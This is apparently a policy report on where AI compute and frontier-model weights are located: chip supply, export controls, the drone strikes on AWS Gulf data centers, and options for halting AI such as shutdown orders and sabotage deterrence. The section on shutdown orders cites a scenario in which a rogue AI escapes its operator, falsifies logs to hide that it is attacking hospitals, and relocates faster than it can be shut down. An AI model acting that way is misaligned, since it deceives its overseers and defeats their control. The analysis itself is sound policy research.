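The main alternative to TSMC for AI chips is in China. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes a growing share of their logic dies. CXMT is starting to produce HBM. This supply chain exists largely because US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, but the same controls also keep it small.

Epoch AI's median estimates are that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, averaging about 0.6 H100e each, while Nvidia's average almost 4. Huawei's total is 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, and would be only 6% even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, make AI chips, but Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese production at about 80%, so including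 them would add little.

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar result a year earlier. It assumed that Huawei would make as many as two million chips in 2026 and still put Huawei's compute at only 4% of Nvidia's. The agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because both draw on the companies' published plans and on uncertain reports about Huawei's production. McGuire also openly argues for keeping the export controls. Still, Huawei's real output would have to be many times higher than either estimate to change the conclusion.

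Memory is the main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese HBM. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest will use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before US controls took effect or obtained illegally afterwards. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. To see what China could sustain without foreign memory, the researchers calculated Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone and split the gap with Nvidia into two parts:

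gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

This gives 73 × 2.7, or about 200, for 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, for 2028. Chinese memory production should grow quickly, but by 2028 Nvidia's chips will do far more arithmetic with each gigabyte. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make around 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even smuggling ten times the domestic supply, an implausible amount, would raise this to only about 11%.

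The second bottleneck is chip performance. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to use older lithography equipment, and its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. A larger share of SMIC's dies are also defective. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's dies worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's at the same generation. Huawei hopes to make up some of the difference by stacking layers of logic, but it does not plan to do this in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia will probably do so two years earlier.

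Comparing only arithmetic speed slightly understates Huawei's output. Running a model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, and by that measure Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1%. Huawei also links many more chips into one system, which can compensate for weak individual chips on some jobs. Its software is a disadvantage, however. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but went back to Nvidia's after failing to complete a training run.

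Huawei's small share of the total is still a lot of compute. On paper, its production for 2026 equals almost nine clusters of the size that trained Grok 4. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, about as much as the world added in 2025. China would then have a substantial source of AI chips that did not depend on Taiwan, even if its output remained far behind Nvidia's. For now that source is minor, and much of its 2026 output still contains foreign parts.

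### Who gets the chips

Export controls limit how many AI chips Huawei can make and how many foreign ones Chinese companies can buy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in December 2024 it announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese buyers rushed to stockpile HBM, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. The total stockpile was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, so the memory controls took nearly two years to have their full effect in China.

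The controls on HBM affected the rest of the market sooner. American designers bought the HBM that China no longer could, and Nvidia's share of world HBM consumption rose from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025. Restricting this one component therefore helped shift AI compute towards the United States.

US rules on exporting finished chips to China have changed repeatedly. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip with the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. A January 2026 rule allowed these sales under case-by-case licenses. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. That would be about a million H100e, more than Huawei will produce in 2026.

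Permission to sell did not quickly lead to sales. In March 2026, with the regulations still uncertain, Nvidia reassigned TSMC capacity from the H200 to its Rubin generation, which American customers had already ordered. CNAS argues that as long as factories are the bottleneck, every chip made for China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. This argument is strong when two chips compete for the same scarce parts, but would weaken if supply caught up with demand. The Trump administration allowed the sales partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia, though the production forecasts give that concern little support.

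If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips make up roughly a third of all AI compute in China. Its estimates of the smuggled total range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e because the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI relies partly on journalists' interviews with sellers, sales contracts and photographs of the chips in China, and it warns that the same chips may appear in more than one line of evidence. Even the low end would be a significant addition for a country so short of advanced chips. But export controls have clearly kept out far more chips than smugglers have brought in, since China accounted for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls took effect.

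Until recently, Chinese companies could also legally use chips they could not import. McGuire noted in late 2025 that they were free to rent American chips through the cloud, though not to own and operate them. This helped make Southeast Asia a center of AI compute for Chinese customers. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extended US chip controls to this kind of remote use. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

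It is too early to see the results in chip counts. The data centers will stay where they are, and some operators may replace their Chinese customers or obtain licenses. Chinese developers would have more trouble finding a substitute. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these data centers entirely. If Chinese hyperscalers rent 300,000 chips from Western clouds and each is worth 2.5 H100e, replacing them would take about ten months of Huawei's entire output at its 2026 rate.

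## Where the weights of closed models are kept

A closed model is one whose developer does not publish the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that the two developers use, so anyone trying to locate the weights has to start with those partners.

### The sites each developer uses

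Epoch AI's June 2026 site records name the known users of many large data centers. The table covers the sites that already had chips.

| Developer | Sites | Owners | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | Amazon (3), SpaceXAI (2), Fluidstack (1) | Indiana, Mississippi, New York, Tennessee |
| OpenAI | 5 | Microsoft (4), Oracle (1) | Arizona, Georgia, Iowa, Texas, Wisconsin |

The seven sites then under construction for OpenAI would add Michigan, New Mexico, Ohio and the United Arab Emirates to its locations, and the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati company G42 to the owners. Anthropic can add sites faster than they can be built, because it can rent buildings that are already running. In spring 2026 it added two sites and a new owner by agreeing to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

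Both lists have large gaps. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic about 1.19 million, by Epoch AI's median estimates. The sites where Epoch's records name OpenAI as a user held about 980,000 then, some of it shared with Microsoft, and those where they name Anthropic held about 700,000. Roughly two fifths of each company's compute was therefore somewhere else, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the real share could be under a fifth or well over half. CoreWeave was one of OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026, and Anthropic rents large numbers of chips from Google, but Epoch's records don't link either developer to a particular CoreWeave or Google site.

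A developer's use of a site also doesn't prove that the site holds a full copy of a released model. Developers rent chips for experiments and training as well as for serving customers, and a building devoted to experiments might hold hundreds of small trial models but no model that the public uses. Sometimes outsiders can't even be sure who uses a site. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst for the claim that Amazon set aside one of the Mississippi sites for Anthropic, and considers it likely, but not certain, that Anthropic is the only user.

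### Why serving customers multiplies copies

Better evidence comes from how companies serve their models. The chips that run a model have to hold all of its weights between them, so each further group of chips, answering other customers, needs another complete copy:

copies in use = chips running the model ÷ chips per group

The weights of a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model would just fit on 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. An operator would more likely use 16, which is two standard servers, to leave room for the conversations in progress. If 100,000 H100s ran this model in groups of 16, they would hold 6,250 copies of the weights. In groups of 320, the number DeepSeek-V3's operators used for its output stage, they would hold about 310.

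Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the size of its models or how it groups its chips. But OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, which amounted to hundreds of thousands of chips at the end of the year. Even if each copy of a model took a group of 320 chips, those chips would have held more than a thousand copies of OpenAI's various models.

Most of these copies are temporary. A chip's memory empties when the power goes off, so the operator has to reload the weights from ordinary storage. Fetching a terabyte from another state every time a server restarts would be slow, so a site that serves a model probably keeps at least one stored copy as well.

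One fire could destroy even a thousand copies of a model's weights if they were all in the same building. Copies end up far apart because of how cloud companies sell access to models.

### Cloud regions

Cloud companies group their data centers into regions, each covering one area, such as Ohio or Mumbai. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, AWS can process a customer's request in the single region the customer chose, anywhere within a wider geography such as the European Union, or in any suitable region in the world.

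The restrictive options help locate weights, because if AWS guarantees that requests to a model never leave a region, the model has to run there. The worldwide option is much less informative, because a region that accepts a request can pass it to another.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 launched on Amazon Bedrock in June 2026 in a single region, Ohio, according to Yun on the AWS News Blog. By August, customers could call its successor, GPT-5.6, from more than 25 regions, according to Dickens in *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*. Fewer regions may process those requests. If a customer in Northern Virginia chooses the US-only option, for example, the request is processed in Virginia, Ohio or Oregon.

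India is a clearer case. In *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026), AWS commits to processing requests to two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, entirely within the country. Both sets of weights must therefore be on machines in India. AWS offers this for customers whose regulators require processing inside the country, so rules about where data is processed have the side effect of bringing American weights into India.

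Anthropic makes similar guarantees across three clouds. Its *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists regional service for Claude through Amazon in the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Google offers it in all of these except Canada, and Microsoft offers it only in the United States, with Europe to follow. Customers who choose a region get the same models as everyone else, including Opus 5. Claude's weights are therefore almost certainly on at least three continents, on machines owned by at least three companies.

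A developer doesn't always run the machines that serve its models. AWS sells Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, which keeps the customer's data within AWS's infrastructure, and through a separate platform that Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic runs the inference itself, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Epoch AI notes that a developer may have no operational control over the compute that a cloud company uses to serve the developer's models.

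Epoch AI estimates that the Claude services that cloud companies run themselves took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The compute that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models may have been as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from that service. To withdraw a model everywhere, a developer would therefore need its cloud partners to act too, and some of them earn money from the model independently.

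### Government and isolated networks

Some copies are on systems that ordinary customers can't reach. AWS runs two American regions, called GovCloud, for government agencies and other customers with sensitive work. Both began offering Terra and Luna in August 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). These are still commercial data centers, and Amazon operates them.

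A copy at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, is much further from the developer's control. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on a classified network. OpenAI had said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that researchers from Los Alamos and two other national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the installation. The network has no outside connection, so somebody had to bring the weights in by hand. *classified frontier* (2026), a newsletter essay, describes them arriving in cases.

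Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, or roughly 2,560 H100e, less than 0.2% of Colossus 2's total. That was enough to give scientists at three laboratories access to what had recently been OpenAI's leading reasoning model. A search for model weights limited to the largest data centers would miss computers like Venado.

OpenAI can't update or switch off the copy of o3 on Venado over the internet. The laboratory's staff would have to do it or let someone in. Venado could keep running o3 even if every commercial cloud stopped serving it. Los Alamos chose to announce its installation, but other agencies may have similar ones that they haven't announced, so the public examples are a minimum.

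### Released and internal models

Developers copy a model's weights to many places to serve customers, so a model kept for the developer's own staff is probably in far fewer. The developer doesn't have to run it on chips in India or Europe to satisfy a customer's regulator, and a few thousand researchers and engineers need much less computing capacity than a billion users would.

Released models show hints of the same pattern. The Indian and GovCloud announcements both omit Sol, one of the three versions of GPT-5.6. Sol is presumably the most capable, since AWS describes Terra as the balanced version and Luna as the fast, cheap one. Anthropic's regional page lists Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 but not the stronger Fable models, though the page may be out of date. Fable 5.1 also comes with extra rules on access, safety review and data retention wherever a cloud offers it, according to AWS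 (2026). Those rules limit who can use the model and how, but not necessarily where its weights are kept.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably train and test their internal models in rented data centers too, and they have reasons to use more than one site. Their engineers now rely on AI for most of their coding, and their safety teams need to run a new model many times to test it. A developer is also unlikely to keep the only copy of a model that was so expensive to train in a single building.

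A model may not stay internal for long. Anthropic had shown a model called Mythos Preview by April 2026, and in June AWS announced Fable 5 as the first generally available model of that class. A government that wanted to act while the weights were still in a few places might have only a few months, and it would need to know that the model existed.

A developer that decided not to release a model would extend that period. The model could still do harm from wherever it was running, but it would be easier to find and switch off, as long as someone outside the company knew where to look.

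### What the loss of one site would destroy

Neither company publishes how many copies of its weights exist, which buildings hold them, or where it keeps backups. The evidence from cloud regions shows that a model is in a country, or near a city, but not how many copies are there. An outsider can often show that weights must be in a particular place, but can almost never rule a place out.

The New Carlisle data center held about 40% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's median estimates are right. If Anthropic had lost the site then, it would have had to ration access and delay research, perhaps for a long time, since chips are scarce. But it would not have lost Claude, because other data centers were serving the same models. Cloud companies already plan for smaller disruptions. Google's worldwide service for Claude automatically shifts requests to other regions when one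 runs short of capacity, IT Brief Australia reported. That helps only while other regions have spare chips, and the loss of a site as large as New Carlisle could easily use them up.

To destroy every copy of a widely served model, an attacker would have to reach several companies' data centers on several continents, along with any isolated government machines that hold it. An internal model would be easier to eliminate, but the attacker would have to know about every copy, including those in storage. If the developer had kept a copy on a drive elsewhere, it could load the weights onto rented chips and run the model again.

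## Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

In early March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. These were general cloud facilities that ran services such as banking apps and government systems, and no public evidence links them to frontier model training. But attacks rarely damage several of a large cloud provider's buildings, so this case helps show how long such damage lasts and how much of the interrupted work can resume from copies elsewhere.

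### The first days

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, and Iran responded by attacking Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, AWS reported that "objects" had struck one of its UAE data centers and started a fire. Around 60 of its services in the region went down, according to 404 Media. AWS named drones as the cause nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, The Stack noted. It said drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted power, and water used to fight the fires had caused further damage in some places.

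The outage affected businesses, financial institutions and government bodies, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working, which the bank blamed on a regional IT disruption without naming AWS. The failed AWS services included rented servers, file storage and databases, which many other AWS products depend on.

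Customers outside the Gulf seem to have noticed little disruption. SecurityWeek's *Iranian Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Highlight Industry’s Vulnerability to Physical Disasters* contrasts this with earlier software faults at AWS, which caused outages around the world. A drone damages only what is near it, unlike a fault in shared software, which can affect every region that runs it.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). As far as anyone knows, Iran wasn't trying to halt AI development, so the strikes are weak evidence about what a campaign with that aim would achieve.

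### Why three zones were not enough

AWS had 39 cloud regions in March, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers that should keep working when another zone fails. The zones of a region are always within 100 kilometers of each other, according to SecurityWeek. They are far enough apart that a fire or a local power failure in one should not affect the next, but close enough for a signal to cross between them in about half a millisecond. A bank can therefore record a payment in two zones before confirming it, without the customer noticing a delay.

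Losing one building is normally a minor event. Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, said that other data centers in the same zone can take over its work, and that AWS shifts work between buildings this way every day. He warned that losing several buildings in a zone could leave too little capacity.

The protection that zones give depends on their failing independently. A simple calculation shows how much:

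yearly chance of losing all three zones ≈ p³ + c

Here p is the chance that any one zone fails by itself in a given year, and c is the chance of an event that disables all three together. If p is 1% and nothing could disable the zones together, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. If c is one in a thousand, the risk is about a thousand times higher, and adding a fourth zone nearby would hardly reduce it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a design that works well against fires and burst pipes can do poorly in a war. All the zones of a Gulf region are in one small area, so the same war threatens all of them.

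The first strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Standard recovery plans in the UAE failed, even for customers who had spread their systems over several zones. In April, a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole Bahrain region went offline, according to Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

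### What was still down in September

On April 30, AWS said restoring both regions would take several months. It had stopped billing customers there, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Some workloads in the UAE region were still running normally, but AWS said the region could not reliably support customers' applications and urged all customers to move out of it.

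In two notices on September 15, AWS admitted that it would never recover some of the data. The table shows how a customer's situation depended on where it kept copies of its data.

| Where the customer's data was | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only in one particular UAE zone | AWS could not restore it |
| Only in the other two UAE zones | AWS was still working on it |
| Only in Bahrain, in one zone or several | AWS could not restore it |
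| In another region as well | The customer could resume work from the other copy |

Customers in Bahrain could have lost all their data even if they had followed the usual advice and kept copies in several zones. AWS said the damage there covered multiple zones and was more than it had designed its multi-zone services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In the UAE, the customers who lost everything had kept it all in a single zone, which cloud companies have always warned against.

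AWS promised an update "in the coming months" on restoring its UAE services and one in early 2027 on Bahrain. Customers in Bahrain will therefore wait at least ten months from the first strike to learn when, or whether, their region will reopen. AWS says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and remains committed to its customers in both countries.

Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so cost alone is unlikely to explain the slow repairs. The war must explain some of the delay. Bahrain suffered new damage while AWS was still dealing with the old, and a company has little reason to install new servers in a building that may be attacked again. Six months is therefore a poor guide to how long the same repairs would take in a country at peace.

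### How customers resumed work

Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) quotes AWS as saying in a statement that most customers had moved to other regions by September, either by restoring backups or by copying data they could still reach. AWS had recommended regions in the United States, Europe and the Asia-Pacific from early on. "Most" is the company's own word, and it could leave out many customers.

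Only one zone in Bahrain had trouble in March, so customers there probably had some weeks to copy out much of their data. Within days of the first strikes, AWS told them to do so. In September it said it had "exhausted every option" for restoring whatever customers had not moved before the region went down.

AWS leaves it to customers to keep backups in a distant region, and some may have had legal reasons not to. Regulators often require banks and government agencies to keep their data inside the country, much like the Indian rules on processing that brought OpenAI's weights to machines in India. AWS has only one region in the UAE and one in Bahrain, so a customer bound by such a rule would have needed another provider or its own machines to keep a copy outside that AWS region. These rules make data easier for a government to control, but they also expose every copy to the same war.

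### If the buildings had held frontier AI

The copies should work at least as well for a frontier model as they did for a bank. Model weights are small compared with the records of a large company, and they don't change from minute to minute, so a copy made last week is still good. The leading closed models already run on several continents. An interrupted training run could also continue if the developer had saved its progress at another site, though it would lose the work done since the last save.

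The customers who left the Gulf mostly needed ordinary servers, and AWS evidently had room for them elsewhere. AI chips are far scarcer, so Anthropic could not move its work as easily if it lost New Carlisle. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions is an AWS partner, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce capacity for AI inference is.

A frontier developer could therefore have the opposite problem from a Bahrain customer without backups, who could rent new servers within hours but had nothing to put on them. The developer would still have its model but too few machines to run it for everyone who wanted it. It is hard to judge from the Gulf strikes how long this shortage would last, because AWS lost only a small part of its capacity. Amazon would surely try much harder to rebuild its largest AI site than a regional cloud facility in a war zone, but it would still face the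 usual construction time and the shortage of chips.

### The UAE campus after the strikes

The strikes also changed plans for future AI data centers, especially in the UAE. In May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42 with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE had spent years persuading Washington to sell it advanced chips, and agreed in return to cut its AI ties with China. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take 20% of the capacity, or one gigawatt. The campus's first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, was to be the same size.

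OpenAI had still not signed a lease by mid-September 2026, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal for *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The Journal described the deal as apparently stalled and the attacks as a huge new risk for American companies weighing such investments. The drones may have stopped the lease, but a deal of this size can also stall over price or the supply of chips, and OpenAI did not respond to the Journal's request for comment.

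Construction has gone better than the lease. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reports that two buildings meant for 200 megawatts are complete. That keeps to the prewar schedule, under which the first 200 megawatts would start up in 2026, though the buildings may not yet be full of working chips. The 200 megawatts are also only 4% of the planned campus.

The phases after Stargate UAE, which make up four of the five gigawatts, may differ greatly from the original plan. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising it because of the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four said the single 26-square-kilometer campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering putting some underground, and two sources said facilities for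 the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains.

Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already built data centers in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. But none of the five largest AI sites is in one, and building hundreds of megawatts of capacity underground would presumably be slower and more expensive. Reuters could not determine how much the changes would cost or delay the project, or how close the authorities were to a final plan.

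G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details to meet the standards for critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it was making "good progress" with the UAE on infrastructure and AI adoption. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond, and SoftBank declined to comment. G42's answer doesn't really contradict the anonymous sources, who also expected the first phase to go ahead with some modifications. Their claims about dispersal concern the later phases, which G42 did not detail.

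OpenAI is still doing business with the UAE. In November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). But OpenAI can take Emirati money and sell to Emirati agencies while running its models elsewhere, so the lease is a better sign of whether it wants to depend on chips in the Gulf.

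Ordinary commercial property insurance generally excludes acts of war, so the owner of chips in the Gulf must buy separate cover or bear the loss if a war destroys them. Lenders and tenants will want to know which. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat now at the Middle East Institute, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states, which had long sold themselves as safe places to invest. He expects every country in the region to look for ways to reduce the risk and reassure its partners.

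If the UAE spreads its data centers out, an attack on any one of them will destroy less. Outsiders will also find them harder to count, since much of the public knowledge of large AI sites comes from satellite images, which show little of a building inside a mountain. But if investors decide that the Gulf is too dangerous and build in Texas or Ohio instead, the UAE's share of the world's AI compute will stay small and even more of it will be in the United States.

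## Sabotage, shutdown orders and treaties as ways to halt AI

Iran damaged Amazon's data centers, but as far as anyone knows, it was not trying to slow down AI. A government that did want to halt frontier AI could order its own companies to stop, agree with other governments to limit or close large sites, or sabotage a rival's sites. Treaties and threats of sabotage work only if other countries can find the AI projects, so they depend much more on physical concentration than a shutdown order, which relies on the company obeying it.

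### Orders to a government's own companies

The clearest test of a shutdown order so far came on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The Associated Press reported the company's announcement in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Commerce revoked the order and the models returned on July 1, according to *The Anatomy of Algorithmic Export Control Revocation*.

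The order stopped people from using the models without anyone having to find a data center, but it left the models intact. Anthropic evidently kept the weights, since it restored the service in under three weeks, and the order, as Anthropic described it, did not stop the company from training new models.

People who distrust such a switch can point to the dispute behind it. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help with cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models shared. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able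 to block the release of a dangerous model, with protection against political favoritism.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export license, effective at once and without public comment. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that foreign developers copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers to huge numbers of questions (distillation). The essay considers this a stretch. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, but because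 the order is no longer in force, a court may never rule on whether it was legal.

Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to model weights, because they are the technology itself. The US government would therefore have a stronger legal basis for forbidding a developer to put weights on machines in India than for forbidding it to serve Indian customers from machines in Ohio.

The US government could try other powers. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal research memo, lists the Defense Production Act and the president's emergency economic powers among the most promising, but concludes that a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. The legal publication Lawfare notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. The government used this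 power to ration metals during the Korean War. In principle it might also let a president take data center capacity away from a developer, but the power is largely untested. Congress has barred the use of the emergency economic powers against "informational materials", which might include what an AI model writes.

All of these powers work best on a company that can comply. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space. The original developer has no control over the adapted version. The system feeds the firm false logs, so the firm doesn't notice that it is breaking into hospitals and utilities.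 If the data center's operator refused to act, officials would have to go to court, which takes time. Even cutting the grid connection might fail, since backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connections.

Physical concentration helps less in stopping a rogue AI system than in stopping a large training run. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the sites that could run a rogue system are more numerous, smaller and less visible. Colgan and colleagues also warn that a shutdown is unlikely to work on a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown.

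The US government has started to claim more authority over AI. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). A June executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*), but the review was voluntary and gave officials no authority to block a launch (Tech Times 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). By October, the administration had an unpublished framework that Conner described as a de facto licensing system (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

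That month a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that didn't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A company that expects these measures may well stop when asked, whatever a court would later decide about the government's authority.

The Chinese government may not need as much formal authority to halt AI. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, notes that China's leading AI companies have close ties to the state and must assist it at any time. A company would have a hard time refusing an order to shut down a model, even though a general duty to assist isn't a specific shutdown power. Beijing has less control over the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

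### The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Neither Washington nor Beijing can order the other's AI companies to stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that each can still stop the other by threatening sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

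The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that alone possessed it might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a strong reason to disable the project before it finishes. A government that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing, and may slow down or negotiate.

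Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of advances would take a year. A rival that started a few months behind could become unable to compete.

Concentration makes the threat of sabotage plausible because a project that needs an enormous, hot and expensive building can't easily hide or protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that the supply chain for the best AI hardware is so fragile that powerful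 states could stall it for months or years. If a country could train the same system on small, scattered clusters, its rivals would lose much of this leverage.

The threat would escalate in steps, from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks and, at worst, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to tell each other in advance what would provoke each step, to put large data centers far from cities, and to allow inspections so that rivals can leave ordinary AI services alone. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers. They cite as a precedent the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would stay vulnerable to the other.

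### Visibility, credibility and escalation

A rival can photograph a data center but can't see what its chips are doing. Arnold argues that chips and buildings are unreliable guides to progress because better algorithms can matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low cost surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or it might miss a new design that put China ahead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that future projects could go underground or spread across distant sites.

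Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, because frightened governments would be tempted to act early on bad information. They argue that inspections would at least give governments better information. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's post, someone who evidently worked on the original paper suggests that states might also agree to keep their compute centralized, so that each side's projects stay vulnerable.

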